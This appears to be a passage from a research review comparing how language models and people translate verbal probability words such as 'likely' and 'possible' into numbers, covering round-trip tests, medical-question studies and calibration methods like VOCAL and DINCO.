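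The paper's abstract reports a "systematic upward bias for negative expressions" such as "unlikely". According to the body, the models' numbers for positive words are also too high, and both shifts are statistically clear. The shift is larger for negative words by an average of only 2.1 points (median 0.9), a difference on the border of statistical significance that Petridis and colleagues call "suggestive rather than established". The abstract is compatible with the body, but someone who read only the abstract could easily conclude that the models treat "likely" exactly as people do.

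The largest gap is for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. But many people also put it near 50%, so a model that does so isn't unusual. The prompt may have encouraged that answer by defining 50 as equally likely to happen or not.

A second version of the prompt asked for a short explanation along with the number. Most models then gave more consistent numbers, but the numbers were no closer to people's. For "possible", though, the numbers from several models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, varied more. Some explanations revealed misunderstandings. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, once gave "impossible" a probability of 90% after reversing the scale. The open model GPT-OSS-20B gave "almost certain" 1% because it had estimated how often the prompt's text would occur in ordinary writing.

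These results come from one wording of the instructions and ten answers per word from each model. The human benchmark dates from 1990, so part of the difference between the models and people could be due to changes in how people use the words.

Earlier language models did far worse. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (Sileo and Moens, 2022) tested GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two small models from 2019. Each test item described a situation and offered two continuations with different probability words. For example, if the situation was a man in a white shirt taking a picture, one continuation could be that it is certain that a man takes a picture, and the other that it is unlikely. The wrong word was always at least 40 percentage points from the right probability. GPT-2 rated the right continuation as the more probable text in 46% of cases, slightly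 worse than guessing, and RoBERTa did so in 53%. Two researchers chose correctly about 90% of the time. After training on such examples, RoBERTa reached 84%.

A harder task required combining statements. For instance, if one event is likely and another is impossible, the two together can't be likely. GPT-2 again scored at chance, while RoBERTa reached 63% without special training and more than 90% with it.

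### From a number to a word and back

To test translation in both directions, Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number between 0 and 100 and asked for a word or short phrase describing that probability. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked for the number. If a model turns 28 into "unlikely" and "unlikely" into 20, for example, the round trip has an error of 8 points. Each model made 150 round trips.

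Two reference values help to interpret the errors. For numbers spread evenly over the scale, a model that always returns 50 is off by 25 points on average, and a model that returns only *k* different numbers has an average error of at least 25/*k*. With five numbers, say 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, that minimum is 5 points. The table gives results for seven of the models.

| Model | Different numbers returned | Smallest possible error | Average error |
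|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |

The best models' words preserve the original number to within about five points. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same company, although Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 6.0 points, was slightly ahead of the larger Opus.

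Qwen 14B, GPT-5.4 nano, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did worse than they would have by always answering 50. The paper describes "a small subset" of models as no better than chance, but only Mistral 7B clearly failed its test of this, and Llama 3 8B was borderline. The researchers shuffled each model's answers 5,000 times to see how often a random pairing did as well as the real one. GPT-5.4 nano passed, so its answers carried some information about the original number despite their large errors.

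A small round-trip error shows that a model is consistent with itself, but not that a human reader would recover the same number. A model could write "likely" for 85% and read it back as 85%, giving an error of zero, while its users take the word to mean 70%.

### The same words in medical questions

In *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) asked four chatbots in March 2025 to interpret ten probability terms in simulated questions from patients. ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 gave no number in about 93% of cases, Grok 2.0 in 76% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 31%. The chatbots gave numbers less often when the condition was serious or the patient sounded anxious. The researchers then changed the instructions to require a single percentage. The table shows the average answers for mild conditions and calm questions, next to human averages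 from an earlier review of health research.

| Word | People | ChatGPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Grok 2.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "very likely" | 84.3% | 77.0% | 90.0% | 82.8% | 79.0% |
| "likely" | 71.9% | 67.5% | 74.2% | 66.8% | 67.8% |
| "probable" | 69.9% | 69.8% | 75.0% | 63.0% | 70.2% |
| "possible" | 43.3% | 24.7% | 55.5% | 13.8% | 26.2% |
| "unlikely" | 17.7% | 18.0% | 20.0% | 18.5% | 20.5% |

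For "likely" and "probable", every model's estimate was within seven points of the human figure. The four models averaged 69.1% for "likely", slightly below the human figure, whereas the 19 models in the later study were slightly above that study's human figure. These small differences evidently depend on the models, the question and the choice of human benchmark.

"Possible" is again the least stable word, but here the models averaged 30%, 13 points below people instead of 14 above. The medical setting may explain part of the reversal. If the models adjust a word's number to the base rate of the event, as people do, they would give "possible" a low number for a medical complication. Jackson and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they found that serious conditions or anxious wording significantly changed the number in 33 of the 40 combinations of model and term.

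The models mostly did not follow the official definition of at least one term. European guidance on drug labels reserves "common" for side effects that occur in 1 to 10% of patients. The four models put "common" at 16.5% to 65.5%, and people put it at 58.7%. So even if a model has information about an official scale, such as the one for American intelligence analysts, it won't necessarily apply that scale when a user asks an ordinary question.

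### Whole sentences and older models

*Use of Probabilistic Phrases in a Coordination Game* (Maloney, Dal Martello and colleagues, 2023) compared the numbers that GPT-4 and people gave to 23 probability phrases, set in either medical or investment advice. Twenty-five people judged the phrases in each setting. GPT-4's numbers were at least as close to theirs as a typical participant's were to the other participants'.

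People, however, used a narrower range of numbers than GPT-4. Where GPT-4 put two phrases ten points apart, the typical person put them about eight points apart. On the researchers' fitted lines, a phrase that GPT-4 put at 80% corresponds to about 68% for people in investment advice and 77% in medical advice. The lines are based on a single run of the model and leave out one phrase in each setting, "low risk" and "not certain", where GPT-4 and people differed sharply.

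*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found a larger gap. *npj Complexity* published the final version in 2026, but the models are much older: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 2, and ERNIE-4 from the Chinese company Baidu. The 17 expressions and the human answers came from the University of Illinois survey of 123 people.

The researchers put each expression into 15 short sentences, such as "They will probably launch before us", and asked each model "with what probability do you think they will launch before us?" For "likely", GPT-4's median differed from the human median by 15 points. For "probable", GPT-4 differed by 10 points and GPT-3.5 by 5. For "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even", GPT-4 had the same median as people. GPT-3.5, the weaker model, was closer to people overall than GPT-4, and the Llama 2 models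 were often further away.

Kejriwal's *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (2026), an article for general readers, illustrates the gap with a model that uses "likely" for 80% while a human reader assumes about 65%. In the preprint, GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 of the 17 expressions and GPT-4 on 12. Ballon's *When "Probably" Isn't Enough*, an account from the researchers' institute of the published version, gives the figure as 13 of 17.

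The 80% is weak evidence about current chatbots. The models are old, and the question asked for the model's own prediction, so the answer could reflect its view of the launch as well as the meaning of "likely". The 123 people had not seen these sentences. In Jackson and colleagues' test, which asked about the word itself, none of the four newer models gave "likely" a probability above 75%.

Other sentences began with "he" or "she", as in "She likely takes the bus to work". For these, the estimates from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied less from sentence to sentence, and for some expressions they were the same every time. Kejriwal writes that estimates often became more rigid when a prompt changed from "he" to "she". The preprint, though, found no significant difference between the two pronouns, and Ballon attributes the rigidity to the presence of either one. That explanation is uncertain because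 the sentences with "he" and "she" were all about daily habits, such as reading before bed, while the neutral ones were about film festivals, airfields and restaurants. The change of subject matter alone could have made the estimates vary less.

The researchers also translated the neutral sentences into Chinese. This moved the medians for "highly likely" by ten points for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and those for "we doubt" by 65 and 40 points respectively. ERNIE-4, which Baidu trained mainly on Chinese text, differed significantly from the English-speaking survey participants on 12 of the 17 expressions, again most of all on "we doubt". Translation may explain that gap, because the usual Chinese verb for "doubt", *huáiyí*, can also mean "suspect". "We doubt it is a military airfield" could then be read as "we suspect it is a military airfield", which implies that it probably is one.

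### The speaker's confidence or the model's own?

The number a listener attaches to "likely" can reflect the word itself, the speaker's situation or what the listener already believes. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment designed to separate the listener's beliefs from the other two.

The researchers started with 60 statements that nobody could check, such as that someone's boss has two pets. They presented each one as a named person's belief, for example "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets." Ninety-four Americans gave the probability from that person's point of view, in steps of five from 0 to 100, for 14 expressions. The reference distribution is the share of their answers at each number for each expression.

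Ten models then answered the same questions: GPT-3.5 (which the paper calls ChatGPT), GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini Pro, two sizes each of Llama 3 and Mixtral, OLMo 7B and Gemma 2B. Each answer's score was the share of human answers that matched it. If 30% of the human answers for "likely" were 70, a model that answered 70 scored 30%. Always choosing the most common human answer would have scored 27.6% on average. Gemini Pro scored 25.4%, GPT-4 Turbo 24.4% and Gemma 2B 8.1%, while individual people averaged 17.6%.

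Seven of the models scored higher than the average person, but the score rewards giving the most common answer, and people's answers vary widely. If that answer is 70, a model that always gives 70 will match people's answers better than most people do. The middle half of the answers from GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and the larger Llama 3 covered a far narrower range than the middle half of people's.

Belem and colleagues then replaced the statements with 60 simple facts and falsehoods. They paired each true statement with a false one, such as "Mercury is the nearest planet to the Sun" with "Mars is the nearest planet to the Sun". They tested whether four of the models could tell which statements were true, and each was right at least 83% of the time. The question was still about the speaker's confidence, so the truth of the statement should have made no difference. If Maria believes it is likely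 that Mars is the nearest planet, she is as confident as someone who believes it is likely that Mercury is.

The six best models nevertheless gave numbers that were seven points lower, on average, when the statement was false. For "possible", the gap between true and false statements reached 49.5 points. A second group of 89 people showed the same tendency much more weakly. Their agreement with the reference distribution fell by 0.9 points when the statements became checkable, compared with an average of 4.3 for the models.

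The effect also appeared in 400 further statements from school science questions, where nine of the ten models gave numbers 6 to 17 points higher for true statements than for false ones. For three OpenAI models, the researchers also measured the gap using the probabilities the model assigned to each possible number, instead of only its top answer. The gap remained, at about 11 points for GPT-4o, 12 for GPT-4 Turbo and 28 for GPT-3.5.

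A model is sometimes right to use its own knowledge. A user who asks for the chance that Mars is the nearest planet wants the model's knowledge, whatever Maria thinks. But using that knowledge can be a mistake when the task is to report what someone else said. Asked for a headline about scientists who found it "probable" that humans are the main cause of climate change, ChatGPT wrote in June 2024 that they "conclude" this. Given a similar text about scientists who found it "probable" that early vaccination increases the chances of autism, it wrote "suggests" and "possible link". The second headline may be better public health advice, but it misreports how confident the fictional scientists were.

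The same effect might have raised GPT-4's number for "likely" in Tang and colleagues' sentences, several of which describe things that are plausible anyway, such as a museum getting crowded on weekends. Petridis and colleagues avoided this effect by giving the models no statement to believe or disbelieve, so their results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 don't show whether newer models still mix their own beliefs with the speaker's.

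### A word without rivals

All these experiments gave the model a word on its own or in a single statement. Some of the statements have unstated alternatives. "The restaurant is likely the cheapest option available" compares one restaurant with all the others, and a statement about a boss's pets leaves open any number of pets. But the researchers averaged the results for these statements with those for ordinary yes-or-no ones, and the prompts included neither a list of alternatives nor their probabilities.

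The evidence that language models match people on "likely" therefore covers only the task of translating the word into a number. People also call an outcome with a 15% chance "likely" when they can see the whole distribution. A language model that learned from human writing could have learned both uses, or only the one that appears when somebody asks for a number.

The numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to nearly 100% for the 19 models, which suits a question with two answers but not one with many. If a model calls fault A "likely" and each of the other nine faults "unlikely", the four medical chatbots' average numbers, 69.1% for "likely" and 19.2% for "unlikely", give a total of 69.1 + 9 × 19.2, or about 242%. Under the additivity rule, the total can be only 100%, so at least one of the words would have to stand for a much lower probability than it does in the translation task.

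Two other kinds of experiment come closer to how a model uses "likely" in an answer. Tang and colleagues also showed GPT-4 a sample of data and had it choose a word for an outcome. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) derived numbers for such words from how often a model's answers were correct, instead of asking the model for them.

The round trip does make a model choose a word for a probability, but it gives the model only that number, with no information about the other possible outcomes. A model that uses "likely" for any outcome clearly more probable than the others could therefore give the same answers as one that uses it only for probabilities above 60%.

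## When a model picks one answer from many, what does its "likely" track?

The raffle design, which keeps one outcome's probability fixed and varies its rivals, could answer this question if applied to a language model. No such experiment has been found, nor has one that varies the number of options in a multiple-choice question and records the model's choice of word. The available evidence comes from calibration research and bears only indirectly on what "likely" means.

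Two studies come close to answering this question. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (2025) compares how models answer a question on its own with how they answer it when given a list of the right answer and three invented wrong ones. The wrong answers had to be plausible and of the same type as the right one, such as wrong dates for a question about a date. But the study measures accuracy and numerical confidence instead of words, and the list also gives a hint by including the right answer, so confidence could change for reasons unrelated to the wrong answers. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o mini for its numerical confidence on 7,870 exam questions with four to ten options. They report the results by academic subject, which doesn't show whether confidence fell as the number of options grew.

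### How benchmarks score a word

Researchers must give a confidence word a number before they can score it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) had models choose from seven phrases ranging from "very low" to "very high". They spaced the phrases evenly from 0 to 1, which puts "medium" at 0.5 and "high" at 0.83.

A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

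ECE = Σ (share of answers in bin) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

Suppose a model always named fault A with "high" confidence and was right 28% of the time. If "high" is taken to mean 0.83, the model's ECE would be |0.28 − 0.83| = 0.55. If "high" is taken to mean 0.6, its ECE would be 0.32.

Another measure, AUROC, avoids part of this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer comes with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so assigning confidence at random scores about 0.5. AUROC depends only on how the confidence words rank, so "likely" can stand for any number below the one for "very likely". But a model that calls every leading answer "likely" scores 0.5, even if it always names the most probable answer, because it uses the same word when it is right and when it is wrong.

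Researchers can also define the words in the prompt. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each tied to a band of ten percentage points. This makes converting the words to numbers less arbitrary, but if a model follows the definitions it is given, its answers reveal little about how it uses the words otherwise.

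Each question in that study had four options, including one unrelated to it. For example, "Golden Gate" was an option for the winner of an engineering award. Such an option is a dud in Windschitl and Chambers' sense. Since every question had one, the results can't show whether duds raise a model's confidence, as they often raise people's.

### Learning a word's number from the model's record

Duan and colleagues' method, VOCAL, calculates a number for each phrase from how often the model is right when it uses that phrase. For comparison, they first compiled human values for 115 phrases from earlier research, averaging 336 ratings per phrase. The human value is 0.655 for "likely", 0.464 for "possible" and 0.850 for "most likely". In Teigen and colleagues' exam question, however, the most likely country had only a 25% chance.

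The prompt gave the models a list of phrases to work naturally into their answers, so it partly determined which phrases they used. If an answer contained several phrases, the researchers averaged their values.

The human values separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-4o on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the AUROC was 0.41 and wrong answers tended to sound slightly more confident than right ones.

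VOCAL replaces the human values with those that best predict whether an answer is right. If *c* is the average value of the phrases in an answer, the loss for that answer is

−log *c* if the answer is right, and −log(1 − *c*) if it is wrong.

The method looks for the values with the lowest average loss. Suppose "likely" is the only phrase in each of 100 answers, and 28 of those answers are right. If *c* is the value of "likely", the total loss is −28 log *c* − 72 log(1 − *c*), which is lowest at *c* = 0.28. So for a phrase that always appears alone, the best value is the share of answers containing it that are right.

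That share doesn't show which sense of "likely" the model used. In the ten-fault example, the share would be 0.28 whether the model used the word in the relative sense or wrongly gave fault A a 70% chance.

Many phrases are rare, so Duan and colleagues add a second term that pulls similar phrases towards similar values:

*γ* Σ *W*ᵢⱼ (*c*ᵢ − *c*ⱼ)².

Here *W*ᵢⱼ is the similarity of two phrases, measured by the three-item sequences they share, and *γ* sets the strength of the pull. If the items are letters, which seems the only workable choice for single words, the method would treat "likely" as closer to its opposite, "unlikely", than to "very likely". "Likely" and "unlikely" share four of six sequences, while "likely" and "very likely" share four of nine. With *γ* at 0.005, the effect may be small.

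The table compares some of the human values with the fitted ones. A dash means the published table has no value for that phrase.

| Phrase | People | GPT-4o, science questions | GPT-3.5 Turbo, medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "likely" | 0.655 | 0.000 | 0.997 |
| "very likely" | 0.853 | 0.355 | – |
| "highly likely" | – | – | 0.008 |
| "most likely" | 0.850 | – | 1.000 |
| "almost certain" | 0.920 | 0.677 | – |
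| "I think" | 0.630 | 0.710 | 0.908 |

Taken literally, the results mean that GPT-4o's "likely" answers were always wrong, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's were almost always right but its "highly likely" answers were almost always wrong. These accuracy rates are not believable as meanings of the words. In Jackson and colleagues' medical test, ChatGPT-4o translated "likely" as 67.5%.

The method could explain the extreme values. The researchers fitted the values on only 300 questions per dataset, so a few answers could decide the value of a rare phrase. Eight of GPT-4o's 23 phrases have the same value, 0.355, including "because" and "can", which hardly express uncertainty. All three published tables also run from exactly 0 to exactly 1. If the researchers rescaled the values, a 0 would mean only that a phrase had the lowest value on the list.

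The paper's sample medical question asks for "the most likely underlying cause", so a model that writes "most likely" may be repeating the question's wording rather than expressing its own confidence.

The paper also reports that models often use "possible" with less uncertainty than people do, but the published tables give no fitted value for that word. The nearest entries are GPT-3.5 Turbo's "could be" at 0.995 and "may be" at 0.999, both from the medical questions. People put "could be" at 0.470.

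The fitted values still predict correctness better than the human ones. For GPT-4o on GSM8K, the AUROC rose from 0.41 to about 0.6. Values fitted to one model's answers to science questions also worked for other models, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.72. So a model's phrases carry some information about whether its answer is right, in ways that are partly similar across models. This is a weaker claim than saying that "likely" has a different meaning for models.

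The datasets don't separate the two readings of "likely" either. GSM8K, its harder version GSM-Hard, and TriviaQA are open-ended, so the model has to generate the possible answers itself. PIQA offers two options, so the two readings nearly coincide. SciQ and MedQA are multiple-choice, but it is unclear whether the models saw the options. DeepSeek-V3.1's final answer to the sample medical question, "autoimmune destruction of parietal cells", was not one of the four choices. Comparing PIQA with the other datasets wouldn't isolate the effect of the number of options, because the subject and difficulty also change.

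### When the options add up to more than 100%

Asking for the model's confidence in every option reveals more, because by additivity the answers should total 100%. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did this with six open models and four-option questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They presented each option in turn as the answer, either in the model's own previous reply or in the user's message, and asked the model how confident it was that the option was correct.

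They measured confidence in three ways. The first was the probability the model assigned to the word "true" when asked whether the answer was correct, the second was a stated percentage, and the third was the scale of seven phrases. Confidence across the four options should have totaled 100%, but the average total ranged, depending on the measure, from roughly 198% to 315% for the model's own answers and from 135% to 243% for the user's.

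The paper's average gaps between the two conditions show that the probability of "true" gave 198% and 135%, and the stated percentages gave 315% and 243%. The verbal scale falls somewhere in between, with the model's answers about 107 points from the user's.

The verbal totals need care because they assume the phrases are evenly spaced. A model that can't tell which of four options is right might answer "medium" for each, which adds up to 200%. If "medium" meant only that no option stood out, each should count as 25%. The stated percentages don't depend on this spacing, but they exceed 100% by even more. The scale doesn't include "likely", so it offers no direct evidence about that word.

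Neither reading of "likely" easily explains why models were more confident in answers presented as their own than in answers presented as the user's. The options and the evidence were the same in both conditions, so there was no obvious reason for an option's probability or lead to change. Yet verbal confidence was 27 points higher on average for the model's "own" answers. The gap ranged from 2.5 points for the larger Llama 3.1 model to 46 for the larger Qwen3 model, and was 22 points for GPT-5.2. The "own" answers included all four options, so the models were often rating answers they would not have chosen.

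Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, found that totals can also fall short. They used 160 items with three mutually exclusive labels, such as those for whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They asked about each label separately, for example "Is it true that the label is entailment?", and all the answers were numbers.

Jev, a model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text, gave the three labels probabilities that added up to 114% on average and to more than 100% for 159 of the 160 items. For Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, the probabilities of "yes" as the next word added up to 71% on average. When the same model wrote its probabilities out, the total was about 103% overall, with 91% for the sentence pairs and 122% for medical research questions. Even within one model, the total therefore depends on the subject and on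 how researchers obtain the probabilities.

Li and colleagues also asked which of the three labels applied. Jev's developer describes this kind of choice question as relative to its options and a yes-or-no question as absolute, which is close to the distinction between the two readings of "likely". Jev's choice probabilities always added up to 100%, but they differed from its yes-or-no probabilities by nine percentage points on average. Rescaling the yes-or-no probabilities to total 100% didn't bring the two sets closer. Asking a model to choose can therefore change the options' relative probabilities as well as their total.

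### Three explanations for the same total

Suppose a model calls both the UK and Russia "likely" in Teigen and colleagues' exam question, where their chances were 25% and 20%. If researchers score each "likely" as 70%, the probabilities for those two countries alone add up to 140%. At least three things could explain the model's answers.

The model may be overconfident and assign each country too high a probability. It may judge each country as a separate yes-or-no question, without checking whether the answers are compatible. Or it may use "likely" in the relative sense for any serious candidate. In that case, its underlying probabilities could be accurate, and the excess would come from scoring the word as 70%.

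The relative reading is least convincing when the model states percentages. For that reading to hold, the model would have to use "70%" to mean that an answer stands out from the others. But in the raffles, competing outcomes had little effect on the numerical estimates people gave.

None of the three explains a total of 71%. Li and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B's next-word probabilities favoured "no" for both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. For Jev, they traced the excess to a small bias on each label. Jev gave a single label 38% on average, whereas consistent answers must average 33.3%. Adding the probabilities of three labels counts that bias three times, so a small error per option can produce a large total.

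Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) propose a further cause, which they call suggestibility, in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*. If a model has little information about a subject, merely seeing a claim in the prompt may raise the model's confidence in it. A model that has never come across the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and also 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990.

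They tested this by having the small model Qwen3-8B judge ten possible answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions. Its total confidence across the ten answers had a higher mean and median on questions it had answered wrongly, which fits the idea that models are more suggestible where they know less. The result doesn't exclude a relative reading of "likely" based on the typicality rule, because ten equally plausible answers are all at the peak, so all ten would be "likely". It may count against other relative readings, on which no answer should stand out when the model knows little.

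The two versions of the ten-fault test would help separate the three main explanations. Fault A is at 28% in both versions, while fault B rises from 8% in the first to 64% in the second.

| Explanation | Does the word for fault A change when fault B becomes stronger? | Percentage for fault A, asked about alone | Percentage when the model gives all ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | No | Too high in both versions | Still too high |
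| Separate yes-or-no judgements | No | Too high in both versions | Close to 28% |
| Relative reading | Yes, from "likely" to "not likely" | About 28% in both versions | About 28% |

These are predictions for pure cases, and a real model could combine all three. Even an overconfident model can copy "28%" from a prompt that gives the probabilities, so researchers would also need ordinary questions, where the model has to judge the probabilities itself.

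### Confidence as readiness to stand by an answer

A model's confidence words might also reflect its commitment to an answer, rather than the answer's probability or its lead over rival answers. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence on a ten-step verbal scale. Each model later saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a fictitious user or say "I don't know". The models had no information about this second step when they rated their confidence.

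For four models without step-by-step reasoning, the verbal ratings predicted correctness only weakly, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.65. They predicted the later decision better, with AUROCs 0.05 to 0.26 higher. The probabilities the models assigned to their chosen options predicted correctness more accurately, with AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.80, and in most cases they were no better at predicting the decision.

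Kumaran then removed the part of the stated confidence that these probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer but was little better than chance at predicting whether the answer was right. The same pattern appeared in four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

A model might keep an answer because its probability is high or because no other option comes close, so this finding fits both readings of "likely". The method could help separate them because it records a probability for every option. An analyst could compare answers with the same probability and check whether the verbal rating is higher when the runner-up's probability is lower. Kumaran's paper compares the ratings with correctness and commitment rather than with the runner-up's probability.

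### Making the model consider alternatives

If models judge each answer in isolation, asking for several candidates should make their confidence more realistic. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Xiong and colleagues that broadly supports this. The models' stated confidence mostly fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, but calibration improved when they gave several guesses with a probability for each.

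A stricter method asks the model for a distribution that adds up to 100%. According to *Hearsay or Fact?*, this reduced calibration error on several datasets with a closed set of answers, and smaller models benefited more. But it made the small model Qwen3-4B worse on a set of difficult mathematics problems. Without this requirement, the confidences in a list of candidates often add up to more than 100%.

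Wang and Stengel-Eskin correct the total afterwards. Their method, DINCO, has the model produce alternative answers and state its confidence in each one separately. It then divides the confidence in the original answer by the total:

adjusted confidence = *f*(answer) / max(1, *f*(answer) + Σ *w* × *f*(alternative)).

Here *f* is the stated confidence as a fraction, and the weight *w* is small for an alternative that repeats another one or could be true along with the original answer. Suppose a model gives fault A 80% and three alternatives 60%, 40% and 20%, with all weights at 1. The total is 200%, so fault A's adjusted confidence is 40%. If the alternatives had received 10%, 5% and 5%, the total would be 100% and fault A would stay at 80%. The adjusted confidence therefore depends on the confidence given to the alternatives, even when the model's stated confidence in fault A doesn't.

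DINCO averages this figure with a second one, based on how often the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. Compared with the best existing method, it reduced the ECE by an average of 0.077 on TriviaQA, 0.092 on SimpleQA (a harder set of factual questions), and 0.055 on biographies. These gains come partly from the repeated answers, so they don't measure the effect of only dividing by the total. But repetition can't explain all of the improvement, since DINCO with 10 calls to the model did better than repetition alone with 100.

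The success of this correction suggests that a model's separate confidence figures are too high overall but still contain useful information about how the answers compare. Overconfidence or suggestibility would produce this pattern if it inflated every figure by a similar factor. The pattern would also fit a model that rated each answer relative to the others. The correction only lowers confidence, so it would not fix totals below 100%, such as Qwen3.8-27B's 71%.

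A model can also have two leading answers, the one it is most likely to produce and the one it rates as most likely to be correct. In Wang and Stengel-Eskin's trivia test, Qwen3-8B's two answers matched on only 592 of 1,000 questions. On the other questions, about four in ten, "likely" could refer to either answer if the model used the word for its leading one.

### When several answers are right

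Questions with several correct answers come closest to varying the competing answers, because the model can be right more often even as the share of its most common answer falls. A model asked 20 times to name a headache drug might answer ibuprofen 12 times and acetaminophen 6 times. Both are correct, so the model is right 90% of the time, although ibuprofen's share is only 60% and acetaminophen's is 30%.

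*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six correct answers. The questions have similar wording but differ in details such as the range of years in "Name one person who received this award between …". The table shows the results for the larger Llama 3.1 model, in percent.

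| Measure | 1 correct answer | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Confidence stated directly | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |
| Confidence stated with several candidates | 81.9 | 73.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |

As the number of correct answers rose from one to six, accuracy increased by 14 points while agreement between repeated answers fell by 15. Confidence should have risen if it tracked the probability of being right, or fallen if it tracked how far one answer led the others.

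Confidence stated directly barely changed and was far too high throughout, so it followed neither very closely. Confidence stated alongside several candidate answers fell by 25 points. This resembles a comparison with rivals, but the model may also have treated the candidates as mutually exclusive and divided 100% among them. Because these are confidence scores, they can't show whether the model would have used "likely" less often. They do suggest that rivals affect a model's confidence much more when the prompt requires the model to name them.

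Wang and colleagues improve calibration by adding up the probabilities of the different answers a model produces, instead of using only the highest one. On a mixture of questions with one to six correct answers, this gave an AUROC of 76.7%, compared with 75.3% for the best existing method. When they first divided the probabilities by their total and kept every answer, the AUROC fell to 50%, because every question then had a combined confidence of 100%. Dividing by the total makes sense for the ten faults, where only one can be responsible, but for the headache drugs it would lower the score of one correct answer because the model also gave another.

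## What does a model mean by a "likely" amount or range?

Someone who asks a chatbot what a new roof will cost may get a "likely" range. The high-probability reading requires the final price to fall inside that range at least half the time, while the relative reading only requires the range to include the most probable price. Which-outcome tasks distinguish between the two readings in people, but nobody appears to have given one to a language model. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tests which conclusions models draw from sentences with "probably", "might" and "must", not which outcomes they would apply the words to. The closest evidence is a second experiment by Tang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 chose a probability word after seeing a sample of numbers.

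### Choosing a word for a sample

In one prompt, GPT-4 received the heights of 20 specimens, from 76 to 117, and had to complete the sentence "the specimen's height … below 99" for the next specimen. The choices were "is almost certainly", "is likely to be", "is maybe", "is unlikely to be" and "is almost certainly not". Half of the prompts offered only "likely", "maybe" and "unlikely". Other prompts used scores or sounds instead of heights.

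The researchers drew the numbers from bell curves centred on 100, with a standard deviation of 10 or 40. They picked a low point and a high point on either side of 100, at five different distances. GPT-4 judged whether the next number would fall below or above the low point, below or above the high point, between the two points, or outside them. Combining these options gave 360 prompts.

Every prompt therefore divided a quantity into only two possible outcomes, inside one range or outside it. Teigen and colleagues presented several ranges of road costs side by side, but none of these prompts included more than one range.

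The "between" prompts still come close to the case where the readings of "likely" give different answers. The middle half of the narrower bell curve runs from roughly 93 to 107 and contains eight of the 20 heights, or 40%. In Teigen and colleagues' cost graph, 95% of people called a central range with 42% of the distribution "likely". But in Tang and colleagues' answer key for five choices, "likely" means 61 to 92%, "maybe" means 41 to 61% and "unlikely" means 13 to 41%, so 40% counts as "unlikely". A model that used "likely" as those people did would lose marks here, but we can't tell whether GPT-4 did this because the published scores combine all six kinds of range.

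Tang and colleagues scored the answers in four ways.

| Metric | GPT-4 is right if | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Pair-wise consistency | it gives opposite words for a range and everything outside it, or "maybe" for both | 180 pairs |
| Monotonicity consistency | its words never move the wrong way as the range grows or shrinks | 72 sequences of five |
| Empirical consistency | its word matches the key for the share of the sample inside the range | 360 prompts |
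| Empirical monotonicity consistency | its words move in the same direction as the key between neighbouring ranges, or stay the same if the key does | 288 pairs |

GPT-4 did better than random choice on all four metrics but scored well below 100% on most of them. It was nearly perfect only on monotonicity, because it often chose the same word for all five ranges. A model that answered "maybe" to every prompt would score 100% on the first two metrics. GPT-4 scored much lower on empirical monotonicity, which does not reward giving the same answer every time.

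GPT-4's results also depended on how many words it could choose from. It was more consistent on opposite ranges with five words than with three, even though a random guess succeeds less often with five (one time in five, compared with one in three). It matched the answer key slightly more often with three words, but random guessing would also do better with three.

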